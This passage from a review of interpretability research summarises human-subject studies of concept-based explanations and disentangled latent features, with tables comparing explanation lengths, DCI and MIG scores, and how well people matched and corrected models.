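In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied longer lists of concepts with 125 online workers. The researchers explained a trained scene classifier with a linear formula that adds or subtracts points for each concept in a photograph. For example, a bed might add 4.2 points to the score for "bedroom" and a sofa might subtract 1.3. Participants marked which concepts they saw, and a program used their marks to update the scores of four possible scenes.

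| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Median time per image | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| 10 example images per scene | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

As the list grew, people took longer and missed more concepts, but the predictions hardly changed. For concepts, the researchers took each person's prediction to be the scene that scored highest based on the concepts that person marked. They used only photographs for which the correct marks would give the model's answer, so any shortfall from 100% came from mistakes in recognising concepts. People did barely better with concepts than with example images, which took less time.

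Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 32 concepts. They base this mainly on how well participants recognised concepts and which explanations they preferred, since their predictions were about equally accurate at all three explanation lengths. When participants chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, and saw how much of the model's behaviour each one captured, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. The limit applies to the concepts a person has to read for one prediction, so a model with thousands of concepts can still meet it if only a few contribute to each answer.

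### Rebuilding a target with latent features

Latent features without names need a different test. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, gave people a slider for each latent feature of a network that generates images. Participants saw a generated image next to a target and had to move the sliders until the two matched closely. Someone who knows what each slider controls, such as size or rotation, can do this in a few moves instead of trying sliders at random.

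The researchers used the dSprites shapes and an artificial set of curves, each the sum of a straight line and a wave. On each data set, they compared three models with five features each: an ordinary autoencoder with no penalty to separate its features, a variational autoencoder, and a model that used the true factors themselves. Fifteen online workers tested all three models on each data set. The table also gives two standard disentanglement scores, DCI and the mutual information gap (MIG), both of which equal 1 when features and factors match perfectly.

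| Data | Features | DCI | MIG | Targets matched | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 |
| Shapes | variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 |
| Shapes | true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves | autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Curves | variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves | true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

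Both scores ranked the models in the same order as the share of targets that people matched. However, with three models per data set, one of them perfect by design, this is a weak test. The scores were less informative about how hard people found the task. The two variational autoencoders had the same DCI score, but people found the one for shapes almost as difficult as the ordinary autoencoder and the one for curves about as easy as the true factors. In the shapes model, two sliders each moved the shape diagonally, which a participant in a small pilot found confusing. In the curves model, separate sliders controlled the slope and height of the line.

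People failed to match a quarter of the shapes even when using the true factors, which have a perfect disentanglement score. The score does not measure how easily a person can recognise a factor or control several at once.

The researchers also applied the task to handwritten digits, whose true factors are unknown. With five features, people matched 38% of targets with the autoencoder, 40% with the variational autoencoder, 51% with InfoGAN (a method that trains two networks against each other) and 62% with β-TCVAE, which penalises total correlation. They did best, matching 73%, with a version of β-TCVAE that combined this disentanglement penalty with concept supervision, using digit labels to give the digit's identity its own control.

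In interviews, all ten students found this model easier to understand than the autoencoder, and several independently gave its sliders the same names, such as "rotation" and "thickness". The online results probably understate the difference between the models, because the researchers excluded people who did not match any digits. For the versions with ten features, they kept 88% of participants for the model with digit labels and only 42% for the autoencoder. But they appear to have tested only one trained network of each kind. Since the random seed can affect disentanglement as much as the choice of method, the results apply to these networks more than to the methods in general.

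Ross and colleagues compared their task with a simpler one, in which people looked at example images and guessed whether one hidden feature was low, medium or high. On the curves, people were right 81% of the time when the features came from the autoencoder, but only 65% of the time when they were the true factors. Participants said they matched images by appearance without trying to understand the features. Some true factors were also poorly suited to the task. For instance, a wave looks almost the same at the lowest and highest values of its phase. A badly chosen task can therefore be as misleading as an automatically computed score.

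### What people could do with each kind of penalty

The clearest benefits were on tasks about the model itself. A sparse last layer helped people predict an image network's choices, the fidelity penalty helped them change a prediction, and separated features helped them control an image generator. When people had to decide something about the world, such as whether an email was fraudulent, showing them concepts helped little beyond showing them the predicted label.

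This difference may come from the tasks rather than the penalties. None of these studies compared two families on the same task or tested whether disentangled features improve decisions. Most participants were online workers without special expertise. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Furby and colleagues that did include people with expertise in dermatology. But it had no group that saw only the label, so it can't show what the concepts contributed.

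Proxies agree best with human results for fidelity, where training improved the proxy and people then completed the task in fewer steps. For sparsity, the agreement depends on what is made sparse. Using fewer features in the last layer helped people predict the network's behavior, but the shortest text selections were no more useful than random words.

For concepts, simulations and human studies differ most on corrections. Experiments such as those by Koh and colleagues assume that users never make mistakes, so they show only useful edits. In the bird study by Bogani and colleagues, people changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones. If one of the six values is wrong, that averages 0.33 useful edits and 0.25 harmful ones. For emails, people changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones, which averages 0.22 useful edits and 0.45 harmful ones.

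Some of the "harmful" edits to emails may have reflected reasonable disagreement. When two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts, they agreed on 90% of the labels for birds but only 74% for emails. Even if a concept penalty trained a model to match one researcher's labels perfectly, its output would still differ from the other's labels on about a quarter of the email concepts.
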